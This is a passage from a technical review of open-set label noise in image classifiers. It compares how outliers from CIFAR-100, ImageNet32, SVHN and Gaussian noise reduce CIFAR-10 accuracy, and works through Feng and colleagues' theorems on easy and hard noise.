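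CIFAR-100 outliers therefore do harm even when no clean image is missing. The result for white noise is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' table, where Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 22.89 points. Missing images are unlikely to explain a difference that large, but Wang and colleagues' noise images started as real pictures, and the training also differed. Rolnick and colleagues tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the best result, which would tend to make every drop in accuracy smaller than at a fixed rate. They found that the best learning rate generally fell as the noise increased.

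They also argue that losing correctly labelled examples hurts a network more than gaining wrongly labelled ones. Their evidence comes mainly from handwritten digits with random labels. Their network needed 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten wrong labels for every correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. The argument may not apply to Wang and colleagues' small network on CIFAR-10, where the remaining clean images seem to have been enough for nearly 80% accuracy.

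### Larger sets and later networks

Wang and colleagues also ran plain training on their 200-class split of ImageNet with 20% noise, this time with augmentation. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, reached 58.51% accuracy, and Inception-v3, another large network, reached 60.73%. They don't report accuracy after training on clean data for these 200 classes, so we can't calculate how many points were lost to the outliers.

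For CIFAR-100 as the known classes, Albert and colleagues measured plain training with ImageNet32 outliers on an 18-layer network. Their sets always contained closed-set noise too. In the results below it stays at 20%, and only the share of outliers changes:

| Outliers | Closed-set noise | Clean images left | Best epoch (%) | Last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 30,000 | 63.68 | 55.52 |
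| 40% | 20% | 20,000 | 58.94 | 44.31 |
| 60% | 20% | 10,000 | 46.02 | 26.03 |

Going from 20% to 40% outliers lowered the best score by 4.7 points, and going from 40% to 60% lowered it by 12.9 more. The second step halves the number of clean images, leaving only about 100 per class, and having fewer clean images probably explains part of the steeper fall. The last-epoch scores are 8 to 20 points below the best ones, a far bigger gap than Lee and Chung saw. Closed-set noise may cause much of that gap, and Lee and Chung's dropout and input noise may have kept theirs small. Two papers could report very different accuracy losses from the same training run if one used the best epoch and the other used the last.

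Some recent experiments draw their synthetic open-set noise from a single source. Zhao and colleagues used CIFAR80N-O, whose outliers all come from CIFAR-100, and Santana and Cordeiro also used CIFAR-100 as their source. Such results can be used to rank training methods, but not to determine whether ImageNet or SVHN images would have done more harm.

The early comparisons also leave out networks pretrained on large image collections. Lee and Chung started from random weights, and neither of the other two papers describes pretraining on other images. Pretraining could change the order of the sources again, because a network pretrained on ImageNet would already have seen many of the ImageNet outliers under their correct labels, but not the house numbers from SVHN.

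## What makes one source of outliers more harmful than another?

CIFAR-100, ImageNet32 and SVHN differ in several ways that could affect how much harm their images do as outliers. CIFAR-100 contains wolves and buses that resemble CIFAR-10's dogs and trucks, ImageNet32 has far more classes, and SVHN's digits look like neither animals nor vehicles. The datasets also differ in texture, contrast and sharpness. No single property explains all the published results, and very few experiments have varied one while holding the others fixed.

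### Resemblance to the known classes

A network detects features such as fur, wheels and edges, and combines them into a score for each class. An image of a wolf labelled "ship" activates many of the same features as an image of a dog. Training on it connects those features more strongly to "ship" and less strongly to "dog", so real dogs become harder to classify. A house number labelled "ship" activates different features, so training on it mostly changes parts of the network that images of dogs rarely activate. On this account, outliers that resemble a known class do the most harm and random pixels do the least. But if a random label happens to suit the image, as when a wolf is labelled "dog", the outlier may do no harm.

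Wang and colleagues suggested that some CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32 images act as closed-set noise, because both datasets have many narrow classes. They weren't trying to explain the results of plain training. They wanted to know why two robust methods, Forward and CNN-CRF, beat plain training on these sources but barely did so on SVHN. Forward adjusts the network's predictions with an estimated transition matrix, and CNN-CRF infers the true labels with a probabilistic model. Both assume that every image belongs to a known class, so they should help most when the outliers behave like closed-set noise. Their gains over plain training at 40% noise were:

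| Noise in CIFAR-10 | Forward (points) | CNN-CRF (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet32 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| Mislabelled CIFAR-10 images | 15.4 | 16.3 |

The suggestion fits ImageNet32 much better than CIFAR-100, where the gains are close to those on SVHN. One possible reason is that images of actual dogs and birds got through the ImageNet filter. Gaussian noise is harder to explain, because both methods gained more on it than on any other outlier source in the table, yet a heavily noised image resembles no CIFAR-10 class. Either the network could still detect traces of the original image, or the gains have little to do with resemblance.

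### Patterns shared by many outliers

Lee and Chung found that all the methods they tested, including plain training, performed well under open-set noise. They "speculate" that this is because the outliers have little in common with each other. They add that ImageNet32 outliers did less harm than CIFAR-100 outliers because they come from more classes.

The idea is that networks learn shared patterns before they memorise individual images. Suppose that a training set contains 2,000 pictures of the digit 7, all labelled "airplane". They share a horizontal bar and a slanted stroke, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. Early in training, the network develops a detector for that shape and connects it to "airplane". This one detector fits all 2,000 wrong labels, and it may also lead the network to mistake real images with similar strokes for airplanes. If the 2,000 pictures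 had nothing in common, their gradients would largely cancel, and no single detector could fit them. The network would have to memorise them one at a time, which would happen later, after it had learned most of what it could from the real airplanes.

In the standard experiments, however, the labels are random. About 200 of the 2,000 7s are labelled "airplane", and the other 1,800 are spread over nine other classes. If the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, each 7 labelled "airplane" contributes −0.9 to the gradient of the "airplane" score, and each of the others contributes +0.1:

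200 × (−0.9) + 1,800 × 0.1 = 0

The detector for 7s therefore gets no overall push towards "airplane" or any other class. From the group as a whole, the network can learn to give a 7 equal probabilities across the classes, which is the best available answer. Clustering could still do harm later, through a different mechanism from learning a false pattern early. To memorise different labels for 2,000 nearly identical pictures, the network has to find tiny differences between them, and that may distort its features more than memorising 2,000 distinct pictures would.

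Lee and Chung's results with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images partly test whether concentrated errors do more harm. In one version, all of a class's mislabelled images received the same wrong label, and in the other they were spread over nine. At 20% noise, about 1,000 images of each class had the same wrong label in the first version, and about 111 had each of the nine in the second. Plain training reached a final accuracy of 79.24% with concentrated errors and 79.50% with scattered ones. On CIFAR-100, the concentrated errors did slightly less harm (52.40% against 50.28%).

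This doesn't refute the explanation, because each class still had about 4,000 correctly labelled images, which outweighed the 1,000 wrong ones. Rolnick and colleagues found something similar on handwritten digits, where concentrating the errors made little difference until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. Outliers have no correctly labelled counterparts, so the training data would do less to offset a concentrated error.

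### Texture, contrast and noise

The low-level properties of outliers could make them either less or more harmful. If their pixel values differ enough from those of normal images, a network might separate them from the other images and memorise their labels without disturbing the known classes. But unusual pixel values could disrupt the processing of normal images in the same batch.

Some evidence supports both effects. Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, repeated experiments by Zada, Benou and Irani, who had replaced some duplicate images of rare classes with pure noise while keeping the labels. When Lee and Lee plotted the network's internal features, the noise images formed a single cluster away from every class, while images from a CIFAR-100 class were scattered among the CIFAR-10 classes. The same pattern appeared in a network never trained on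 noise images. They also gave the trained networks 1,000 new noise images, and the networks classified every one as a bird, a deer or a frog. The networks assigned CIFAR-100 images to a wider range of classes.

The disturbance comes from batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and variance over the current batch. Noise images change those averages for every other image in the batch. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class is 100 times the size of its smallest, Lee and Lee got these results:

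| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No noise images | 83.22 |
| Noise images, normalised together with real ones | 81.81 |
| Noise images, normalised separately | 85.04 |

The same noise images lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when the network normalised them together with the other training images, and raised it by 1.8 points when it normalised them separately. The benefit is less certain than the harm, though. On the full, balanced CIFAR-10, separately normalised noise raised accuracy from 87.16% to 88.57% in a large network but lowered it from 86.51% to 86.19% in a smaller one.

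Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by nearly 23 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment, while white noise had almost no effect in Rolnick and colleagues'. Batch normalisation might help explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. Wang and colleagues' network used it in every convolutional layer, and the noise they added had roughly 20 times the variance of CIFAR-10's pixels, unless they clipped the result. Rolnick and colleagues' noise had the same variance as the pixels.

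### Checking the explanations against the published order

The table compares four versions of these ideas with the main results for plain training. Lee and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 did more harm than ImageNet32, as did Lee and Chung. The other three findings come from Wang and colleagues. CIFAR-100 counts as closer to CIFAR-10 here because both come from the same collection of small photographs.

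| Explanation | ImageNet32 worse than CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 worse than ImageNet32 | SVHN worst | Gaussian noise mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers resembling known classes do more harm | only if real dogs and trucks got past the filter | fits | does not fit | fits |
| Outliers from fewer classes do more harm | does not fit | fits | fits | fits, if every noise image counts as its own class |
| Networks easily set aside images with unusual pixels | does not fit | fits | does not fit | fits |
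| Images with unusual pixels upset normalisation | fits weakly | does not fit | fits | does not fit |

The class-count explanation fits the results best, but the condition in its last cell matters. Any two noise images have almost no pixels in common, yet Lee and Lee's network placed all the noise images in one cluster. The network may therefore treat them as 20,000 examples of a single class. If it does, the explanation predicts that they do a great deal of harm.

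Wang and colleagues' result for ImageNet32 is the clearest case where the class-count explanation fails, because ImageNet has many more classes than CIFAR-100 with or without filtering. More generally, an explanation that depends only on the sources predicts the same order of harm in every experiment, but the experiments produced both orders.

Both groups also offered their explanations after seeing the results. Lee and Chung support the role of class count by citing their comparison between ImageNet32 and CIFAR-100, but those datasets differ in much more than their number of classes.

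### Experiments that come close to varying one property

Rolnick and colleagues' experiment with added images comes closest to testing the effect of resemblance under plain training. Mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did the most harm, followed by CIFAR-100 images and then white noise, as expected if closer resemblance makes outliers more harmful. But the number of classes also rose from 10 to 100, and white noise has no classes in the ordinary sense, so the number of classes could also explain this order.

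*Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (2014) tested outliers from two highly varied sources. The first experiment added random pictures from Tiny Images, a collection made by searching the web for about 75,000 nouns, to CIFAR-10. Even a large number of these outliers did not significantly reduce the accuracy of plain training. The second experiment kept 600,000 ImageNet images from 1,000 known classes and added randomly labelled pictures from the full ImageNet collection, which has 22,000 categories. Plain training was "quite robust" to these too. Lee and Chung's explanation predicts both results, but the paper did not test outliers from only a few classes for comparison, and adding outliers is milder than replacing training images with them.

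*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* varied the number of outlier classes directly. It added 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, drawn from different numbers of classes, to a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% of its labels wrong. Accuracy was about 81.56% every time. However, each outlier received a new random label in every epoch, so the network could not memorise a fixed label for any outlier or learn a lasting pattern linking a group of outliers to one label. The result is therefore weak evidence about the ordinary case, where labels stay the same. In the same paper, the method reached 80.24% with Gaussian noise as the outliers and 82.03% with natural images. In a separate test that blended outliers with known-class images, it did best with outliers alone.

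A broader comparison of sources comes from semi-supervised learning. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, gave networks 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 unlabelled ones, then added 50,000 unlabelled outliers from different sources. The networks trained on their own confident predictions. With a method called FixMatch, accuracy was 71.3% without outliers and fell by these amounts:

| Outlier source | Loss (points) |
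|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8.8 |
| STL-10 | 8.0 |
| MNIST | 3.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.3 |
| SVHN | 0.8 |

STL-10 (a set of photographs of animals and vehicles), MNIST and SVHN each have ten classes, so class count can't explain the differences in their effects, but resemblance to CIFAR-10 can. However, STL-10 is a doubtful source of outliers because nine of its ten classes are also in CIFAR-10. The results also varied by two to six points between runs. With another method, FlexMatch, the drop was 9.8 points with SVHN and 10.8 with STL-10.

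In Chen and colleagues' experiment with FixMatch, SVHN images passed the confidence threshold slightly more often than CIFAR-100 images, relative to known-class images. For SVHN, this doesn't support their argument that the threshold often keeps out the less similar outliers. SVHN also concentrated the network's predictions on a few classes. An index of that concentration, which is zero when predictions are spread evenly, rose from 0.14 to 0.55 with SVHN but only to 0.23 with CIFAR-100. Similar pictures do seem to get similar predictions as a group, as Lee and Chung's explanation requires, but in this experiment the grouping reduced FixMatch's accuracy only a little.

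A design from research on OOD detection would separate these properties better. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) describes experiments with outliers from one ImageNet-based source, some reducing the number of images with the number of classes fixed, and others reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to 100 with the number of images fixed. The experiments measured how well models detect unfamiliar images at test time, but the same design would work for label noise. A 20% noise rate on CIFAR-10 requires 10,000 outliers, which ten full ImageNet classes could supply. One could compare outliers from 10, 75 and 748 classes, all with fixed random labels, while keeping everything else the same.

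### Friendly and unfriendly outliers

Instead of asking which dataset does the most harm, one can ask which individual images do. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data*, call unlabelled images "friendly" if training on them helps the network classify the known classes, and "unfriendly" if it hurts. Their method, WiseOpen, judges an image by its gradient, the change to the network that training on it would call for. It first averages the gradients of the labelled images, then keeps an unlabelled image x if

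‖g(x) − ḡ‖ < √ρ,

where g(x) is the image's gradient, ḡ is the labelled average and ρ is a threshold. The method thus drops images whose gradients are far from the average of the labelled ones.

A theorem supports this choice by bounding how far the trained network's expected loss can be above the lowest possible loss. With n labelled images alone, the bound shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n. Adding m friendly images improves it to log(n + m)/(n + m). If unfriendly images are also included, the bound no longer shrinks as the dataset grows.

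That last result gives only a loose upper bound, which doesn't show that training fails. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per class, FixMatch reached 90.48% accuracy using all the unlabelled images, compared with 63.16% for training on the labelled images alone. Most of those unlabelled images belonged to known classes, which probably explains much of the gain. The theorem also assumes that friendly images have low-variance gradients and unfriendly ones have high-variance gradients, so it can't be used to determine whether an image of a wolf or a house number is friendly.

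Selection brought modest improvements. On Tiny ImageNet it raised the accuracy of OpenMatch, a method built for unlabelled data with outliers, from 47.33% to as much as 49.75%, but FixMatch did slightly worse with selection. Computing a gradient for every image in every epoch is slow, so Yang and colleagues also tested faster versions that update the selection every ten epochs or use the loss instead of the gradient. In one CIFAR-10 setting, 20,000 of the 49,100 unlabelled images were outliers, and the fixed-quota version discarded only 2,455 images when used with OpenMatch. More than 17,000 outliers therefore stayed in the set that WiseOpen treated as friendly.

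Yang and colleagues took their outliers from held-out classes of the same dataset, so they couldn't test whether CIFAR-100 outliers are less harmful than SVHN outliers. They increased the number of CIFAR-100 outlier classes from 40 to 70, but this also reduced the number of known classes from 60 to 30.

WiseOpen's outliers also had no given labels. In open-set label noise, the gradient for a picture of a 7 depends on whether its label is "airplane" or "ship", so the criterion's result would depend on the label as well as the image. WiseOpen also needs correctly labelled images to compute the average gradient, and in a training set with open-set noise, we don't know in advance which images those are.

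## Are outliers less harmful than mislabelled images?

With plain training at the same noise rate, outliers usually reduce accuracy less than mislabelled images of the known classes do. Two of the three early studies found a large difference, but in the third, most outlier sources did slightly more harm than mislabelled images. In 2025 Feng and colleagues published a theorem that outliers are less harmful, but it leaves out what is probably the main way borrowed images do damage.

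### The two kinds of noise at equal rates

At the same noise rate, both kinds of noise leave the same number of correctly labelled images. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from how the noisy images affect the network.

The table shows how many points of accuracy plain training lost compared with training on clean data. It includes three forms of closed-set noise. In the first, the wrong labels are random. In the second, all the mislabelled images of a class get the same wrong label. For the third, which they call semantic noise, Lee and Chung picked the images on which networks trained on clean data disagreed most, and gave each one the wrong label to which those networks assigned the highest average probability.

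| Study | Known classes | Noise rate | Random wrong label | Same wrong label | Semantic noise | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 40% | 22.47 | – | – | 21.93 to 28.41 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 38.69 | – | – | 7.23 to 15.10 |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11.09 | 11.35 | 9.30 | 2.32 to 3.85 |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-10 | 40% | – | 33.09 | 18.95 | 4.69 to 7.95 |
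| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-100 | 20% | 14.10 | 11.98 | 7.50 | 5.30 |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-100 | 40% | – | 26.74 | 14.82 | 11.06 |

With 60% random wrong labels, Lee and colleagues' DenseNet fell to 55.42% accuracy, compared with 79.01% with the most harmful source of outliers. Accuracy at this rate of closed-set noise depends heavily on the network. In the same paper, a 34-layer ResNet reached 39.96%, and a 44-layer ResNet in a different set-up reached 62.45%. Even the highest of these is more than 16 points below the DenseNet's worst open-set result.

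In all of Lee and Chung's results, outliers did less harm than mislabelled images, though the gap was smaller for semantic noise on CIFAR-100. Some of the damage from mislabelled images came late in training. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 images were mislabelled, with those in each class all given the same wrong label, accuracy peaked at 68.77% and ended at 57.50%, whereas with outliers it hardly fell from its peak. Stopping at the best epoch would have narrowed the gap but not closed it, since the peak with CIFAR-100 outliers was 82.71%.

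In Rolnick and colleagues' experiment with added images, CIFAR-100 outliers did about half as much harm as mislabelled images, which agrees with these two studies.

### The study that disagrees

Wang and colleagues' network reached 62.38% accuracy with 40% random wrong labels. Of their six outlier sources, only CIFAR-100 gave higher accuracy, by half a point. Gaussian noise was about as harmful as closed-set noise, and the other four sources lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 6 points more than closed-set noise did.

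It would be natural to blame the small network or the lack of augmentation, but the closed-set results count against a general weakness of the set-up. The three studies agree rather well on how much random wrong labels cost on CIFAR-10:

| Study | Loss at 20% (points) | Loss at 40% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10.68 | 22.47 |
| Lee and colleagues | 13.10 | 21.77 |
| Lee and Chung | 11.09 | – |

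So Wang and colleagues' network scored about as well as a 100-layer DenseNet with ordinary wrong labels, but its open-set scores are unusual. The cause seems to have affected outliers in particular. It may be the way they prepared the outside images, or the network may have performed poorly on unfamiliar pictures. As with ImageNet32 alone, lookalikes that got past the class filter can't explain open-set scores below the closed-set one.

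### What changes when there is a defence

All of these comparisons use plain training. A robust training method can shrink or reverse the difference, because mislabelled images have a correct label to recover, unlike outliers such as house numbers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the loss-correction method Forward reached 77.81% accuracy with 40% closed-set noise and 56.70% with SVHN outliers. Lee and Chung's method, LTEC, trains only on images whose loss stays low over several epochs. At a 40% noise rate, it reached 86.36% when all the mislabelled images from a given class received the same wrong label, and 86.37% with CIFAR-100 outliers. With plain training, accuracy differed by 25 points between these two training sets.

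Outliers can still lower accuracy. *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* reports that they did so significantly on a version of CIFAR-100 that already had 80% symmetric closed-set noise. This doesn't conflict with the results above, because adding outliers to a noisy set raises its total noise. A fair comparison keeps the total noise rate fixed and changes only the proportions of outliers and mislabelled images. *EvidentialMix* does this at total noise rates of 30% and 60%, raising the closed-set share from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points, but it tests only robust methods. Feng and colleagues make the comparison theoretically for plain training, one image at a time.

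### A transition matrix with unknown classes

The usual transition matrix has only the A known classes as its rows and columns, so it holds no information about unknown classes, as *Extended T* (2020) points out. That paper extended it, but, according to Feng and colleagues, treated all outliers as members of one class. A single row would force wolves and buses to have the same label probabilities. Feng and colleagues use one row for each of B unknown classes:

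T = [ T_in  0 ]
  [ T_out  0 ]

T_in covers images of known classes, and T_out covers outliers. The columns of zeros are there because no image ever carries the label of an unknown class. If P(i | x) is the probability that image x truly belongs to class i, the probability that it carries label j is

P_noisy(j | x) = Σᵢ P(i | x) · Tᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all A + B classes. The matrix can be different for every image. For a practical method this would be a serious problem, since nobody can estimate a separate matrix for each image from noisy labels alone without further assumptions. Feng and colleagues only reason about the matrix, so they don't need to estimate it.

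Besides its open-set share O, the total probability on the unknown classes, every image has a closed-set share C. This is the probability that it belongs to a known class and carries a different known label:

C = Σᵢ (1 − Tᵢᵢ) · P(i | x), summed over the known classes.

Their sum, O + C, is the image's noise ratio.

### Measuring the harm

Suppose that the trained classifier predicts class ŷ for image x. Its error there is

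E = (1 − P(ŷ | x, known)) · P(x, known).

The first factor is the probability that ŷ is wrong, given that the image belongs to a known class. The second is the probability of encountering x as a member of a known class. Even a perfect classifier makes some errors on ambiguous images, so Feng and colleagues subtract the lowest possible error, E*. The difference, ΔE = E − E*, is the error rate inflation.

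The prediction ŷ depends on how training went, which is hard to describe exactly. Feng and colleagues therefore analyse two extremes and argue that real training lies between them:

- In the fitted case, the classifier has learned the noisy label probabilities for x and predicts the most probable label. A simple classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network comes close to this, because it has too little capacity to store individual labels.
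- In the overfitted case, the classifier has memorised the label that x happens to carry and predicts that. Large networks trained from scratch on small noisy datasets tend to end up here.

### The theorem on open-set and closed-set noise

Feng and colleagues' Theorem 3.8 compares two images, x₁ with a larger open-set share and x₂ with a larger closed-set share. It makes three assumptions:

- The two images have the same noise ratio, so O₁ + C₁ = O₂ + C₂.
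- They are equally likely to appear in the data.
- Each almost certainly belongs to one particular class, known or unknown.

Then, by the theorem, ΔE₁ < ΔE₂ in both the fitted and the overfitted case, so the image with more open-set noise raises the error less.

Without the last assumption, the noise shares alone don't determine the harm, as a small example from Feng and colleagues shows. For an image with clean probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 for two known classes and 0.7 for an unknown one, they construct two matrices that both give a closed-set share of 0.2. The label probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 with the first matrix and 0.45 and 0.55 with the second, so a fitted classifier would predict the first class in one case and the second class in the other. Given that the image belongs to a known class, the second class is twice as likely as the first, so the chance of error is two thirds with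 the first matrix and one third with the second.

Requiring one dominant class removes this ambiguity, but it also leaves only one comparison with much content. If x₁ is almost certainly an outlier, its open-set share is close to 1, and so is its noise ratio. For x₂ to have the same ratio with a small open-set share, it must be an image of a known class that almost always carries a wrong label. (The two images could also be of the same kind, both outliers or both not, but then their open-set shares hardly differ.)

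The inequality follows from this. A classifier trained on x₂ misclassifies it nearly every time, in both the fitted and the overfitted case. The outlier x₁ does less harm because P(x₁, known) is close to zero, so the classifier's prediction for it hardly affects the test error.

Typical noisy datasets also differ from this pair of images. With 40% random closed-set noise in CIFAR-10, each image has a 60% chance of keeping its correct label and about a 4.4% chance of getting any particular wrong one. A classifier that fitted these probabilities exactly would still choose the right class every time, so in the fitted case neither kind of noise would raise the error.

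Feng and colleagues nevertheless measured a clear difference on CIFAR100-O and ImageNet-O. They trained an 18-layer network from scratch to represent the overfitted case, and a linear classifier on a frozen pretrained network to represent the fitted case. Open-set noise lowered accuracy much less than closed-set noise in both. The gap in the fitted case probably has to do with imperfect fitting to a limited number of images, which the theorem doesn't model.

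### Easy and hard open-set noise

Outliers can also differ in how they get their labels. Feng and colleagues call open-set noise easy if each outlier class is spread evenly over all A known classes, so every entry of T_out is 1/A. They call it hard if each outlier class always gets the label of the most similar known class, so every row of T_out has a single 1. The older experiments with borrowed images used easy noise, whereas a web search for "cat" that returns leopards produces noise closer to the hard kind.

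Outliers also seem to divide like this during training, regardless of their labels. In *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* (2023), images from some unknown classes merged into a single known class, while images from other unknown classes spread evenly across the known classes.

Theorem 3.10 compares the two kinds of labelling. It assumes two images with identical clean probabilities, hence the same open-set share, and no closed-set noise. It doesn't assume a dominant class. The claims are:

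- Fitted case: ΔE(easy) ≤ ΔE(hard)
- Overfitted case: ΔE(easy) ≥ ΔE(hard)

So easy noise should do no more harm when the classifier has learned the label probabilities, and hard noise should do no more harm when it has memorised the labels.

Take an image with clean probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for three known classes and 0.5 for an unknown class. If the image does belong to a known class, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The best prediction is class 1, with an error of 0.4. (All the errors here leave out the factor P(x, known), which is the same throughout.) Now the 0.5 has to go somewhere, because the image must carry one of the three labels:

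| Where the 0.5 goes | Label probabilities | Fitted prediction | Fitted error | Expected error if memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all three | 0.467, 0.267, 0.267 | class 1 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| All to class 2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | class 2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| All to class 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | class 1 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

The fitted classifier predicts the class with the highest label probability. Spreading the 0.5 evenly adds about 0.167 to each class, so class 1 still has the highest probability. Assigning all of it to class 2 changes the prediction and doubles the error.

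A classifier that memorises will instead predict whichever label the image happened to receive. Class 1 is wrong with probability 0.4, and the other two are wrong with probability 0.8. For uniform labels the expected error is therefore

0.467 × 0.4 + 0.267 × 0.8 + 0.267 × 0.8 ≈ 0.61.

The same sum gives 0.68 when the 0.5 goes to class 2 and 0.48 when it goes to class 1.

### Which mapping the second inequality needs

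The fitted half of Theorem 3.10 always holds. Easy noise adds the same amount to every known class, so it can't change which one is largest and causes no inflation. Hard noise can't cause less, because inflation is never negative.

The result for the overfitted case is less well supported. In the table, sending the 0.5 to class 2 gives a higher expected error than spreading it evenly (0.68 against 0.61), which contradicts the theorem. Sending it to class 1 is consistent with the theorem.

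The definitions show when the inequality holds. Write q for the clean probabilities among the known classes, which are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the example. A memorised label is correct with probability q for its class. The part of the label probability that comes from the known classes is the same for easy and hard noise, so only the outlier part matters. Under easy noise, outlier labels are correct with an average probability of 1/A. Under hard noise, they are correct with the average q of the classes that receive them, weighted by how much probability each receives. This gives

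expected error (easy) − expected error (hard) = O · (q̄ − 1/A),

where q̄ is that weighted average. Hard noise therefore does no more harm than easy noise exactly when q̄ is at least 1/A. Class 2 has a q of 0.2, below one third, and class 1 has 0.6.

The theorem does not state this condition. The word "similar" in the definition of hard noise may informally imply it, since an image that could be a wolf is also more likely to be a dog than a ship. But the formal definition only requires each row of the matrix to contain a single 1, so it would allow wolves to be labelled as ships.

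Feng and colleagues attribute the milder effect of hard noise to its "concentrated mapping". In this calculation, hard noise is milder because its labels suit the images, and concentration alone makes no difference. If each unknown class were mapped to one known class chosen at random, q̄ would be 1/A on average, and the expected error would be the same as for easy noise.

Hard noise can be strictly worse than easy noise when fitted and strictly better when memorised. This happens only if the outlier probability goes to a class that is fairly likely but not the most likely. For example, suppose the clean probabilities are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05 for three known classes and 0.5 for an unknown class, which hard noise always labels as class 2 and easy noise spreads evenly over the known classes. The fitted error is then 0.5 for easy noise and 0.6 for hard noise, while the memorised error is about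 0.62 for easy noise and 0.59 for hard noise.

### Results on CIFAR100-O

Feng and colleagues trained with easy and hard noise on CIFAR100-O, using ordinary cross-entropy and two losses designed to tolerate wrong labels:

| Loss | Noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | easy | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.770 | 0.714 |
| GCE | easy | 0.854 | 0.810 | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| SCE | easy | 0.846 | 0.822 | 0.787 | 0.729 |
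| Cross-entropy | hard | 0.872 | 0.847 | 0.842 | 0.829 |
| GCE | hard | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.800 |
| SCE | hard | 0.871 | 0.854 | 0.840 | 0.814 |

With cross-entropy, going from 10% to 40% noise cost 13.2 points when the labels were random and only 4.3 points when they went to the most similar class. At 40% the two kinds of labelling are 11.5 points apart. Hard noise did less harm with every loss and at every rate, as the theorem predicts for networks that memorise. In the experiments with a frozen network, easy and hard noise behaved differently, which Feng and colleagues also consider consistent with the theorem. (Accuracy is not the only thing that matters, and hard noise made OOD detection worse in both set-ups.)

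Given these results, the older experiments may overstate how much accuracy a network would lose to outliers with more fitting labels. The results also fit the suggestion that an outlier does little harm when its label suits it, as when a wolf is labelled "dog".

Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) uses the loss (1 − p^k)/k, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label and k is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^k, so labels with a low p have less influence. With k = 0.7, a label with a probability of 0.1 keeps about 20% of the weight it has under cross-entropy, and one with a probability of 0.9 keeps about 93%. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds a second term to cross-entropy, with the prediction and the label swapped. This term has an upper limit, however unlikely the label is.

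Neither loss helped much. SCE beat cross-entropy by 1.5 to 1.8 points with easy noise at rates of 20% and above, but was 1.5 points worse with hard noise at 40%. GCE was worse than cross-entropy at every rate of hard noise, by 2.9 points at both 30% and 40%. Feng and colleagues consider the differences small and find this unsurprising, because the theory behind such losses doesn't account for outliers.

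GCE may handle hard noise particularly badly. An outlier with a fitting label soon gets a high probability, so the loss gives it nearly full weight. Correctly labelled images that are difficult to classify start with a low probability and get less weight. GCE could then be ignoring useful images while keeping the outliers, though these accuracies alone can't confirm that.

### Damage through shared weights

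Both theorems measure the error at the noisy image itself. Feng and colleagues describe this as a deliberate simplification that holds everything constant except one image. This is reasonable for closed-set noise, because the test set contains images much like a mislabelled cat. But no CIFAR-10 test image looks like a house number, so P(x, known) is essentially zero for an SVHN picture, and the theory gives an inflation of zero whatever the network predicts for it.

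Outliers caused substantial harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With 40% outliers from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, plain training reached 56.44% accuracy, while their robust method reached 77.73%. Both methods used the same training set and so had the same clean images to learn from. Most of the 21-point difference must therefore come from how the house numbers affected the network's classification of other images.

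They can do this because a network uses the same weights for every image. Consider one training step on an outlier x, and look only at the last layer, which turns a list of features h into class scores. The step changes the score of class c for a test image x′ by

η · (t_c − p_c) · h(x)·h(x′).

Here η is the learning rate, t_c is 1 for the outlier's label and 0 for the other classes, and p_c is the network's predicted probability of class c for the outlier. The dot product h(x)·h(x′) measures how strongly the two images activate the same features. The test image's scores don't change if the images share no active features, but if they overlap, training on a house number labelled "ship" also raises the "ship" score of a dog image. Training also changes the earlier layers, so outliers can alter the features themselves.

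This route may also explain the results on CIFAR100-O better than Theorem 3.10 does. Most CIFAR-100 photographs clearly show one thing, and a picture of a tiger has almost no chance of being a leopard. P(x, known) is therefore small, and the theorem predicts almost no inflation for either kind of labelling. Yet easy and hard noise ended up 11.5 points apart. A more likely reason for the gap is that a classifier trained on a tiger labelled "leopard" learns to connect fur, paws and a cat's face with "leopard", which is mostly right for real leopards, while the label "bus" makes it connect those features with the wrong class. If so, the theorem predicts the right order but doesn't describe the main cause.

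The experiments used to represent the fitted and overfitted cases also differ in more than memorisation. With a frozen network, outliers can affect only the last layer, but when the network is trained from scratch, they can change every layer. If easy noise is relatively mild in the frozen set-up, this could be partly because the effects of random labels largely cancel out in the last layer and cannot damage the features.

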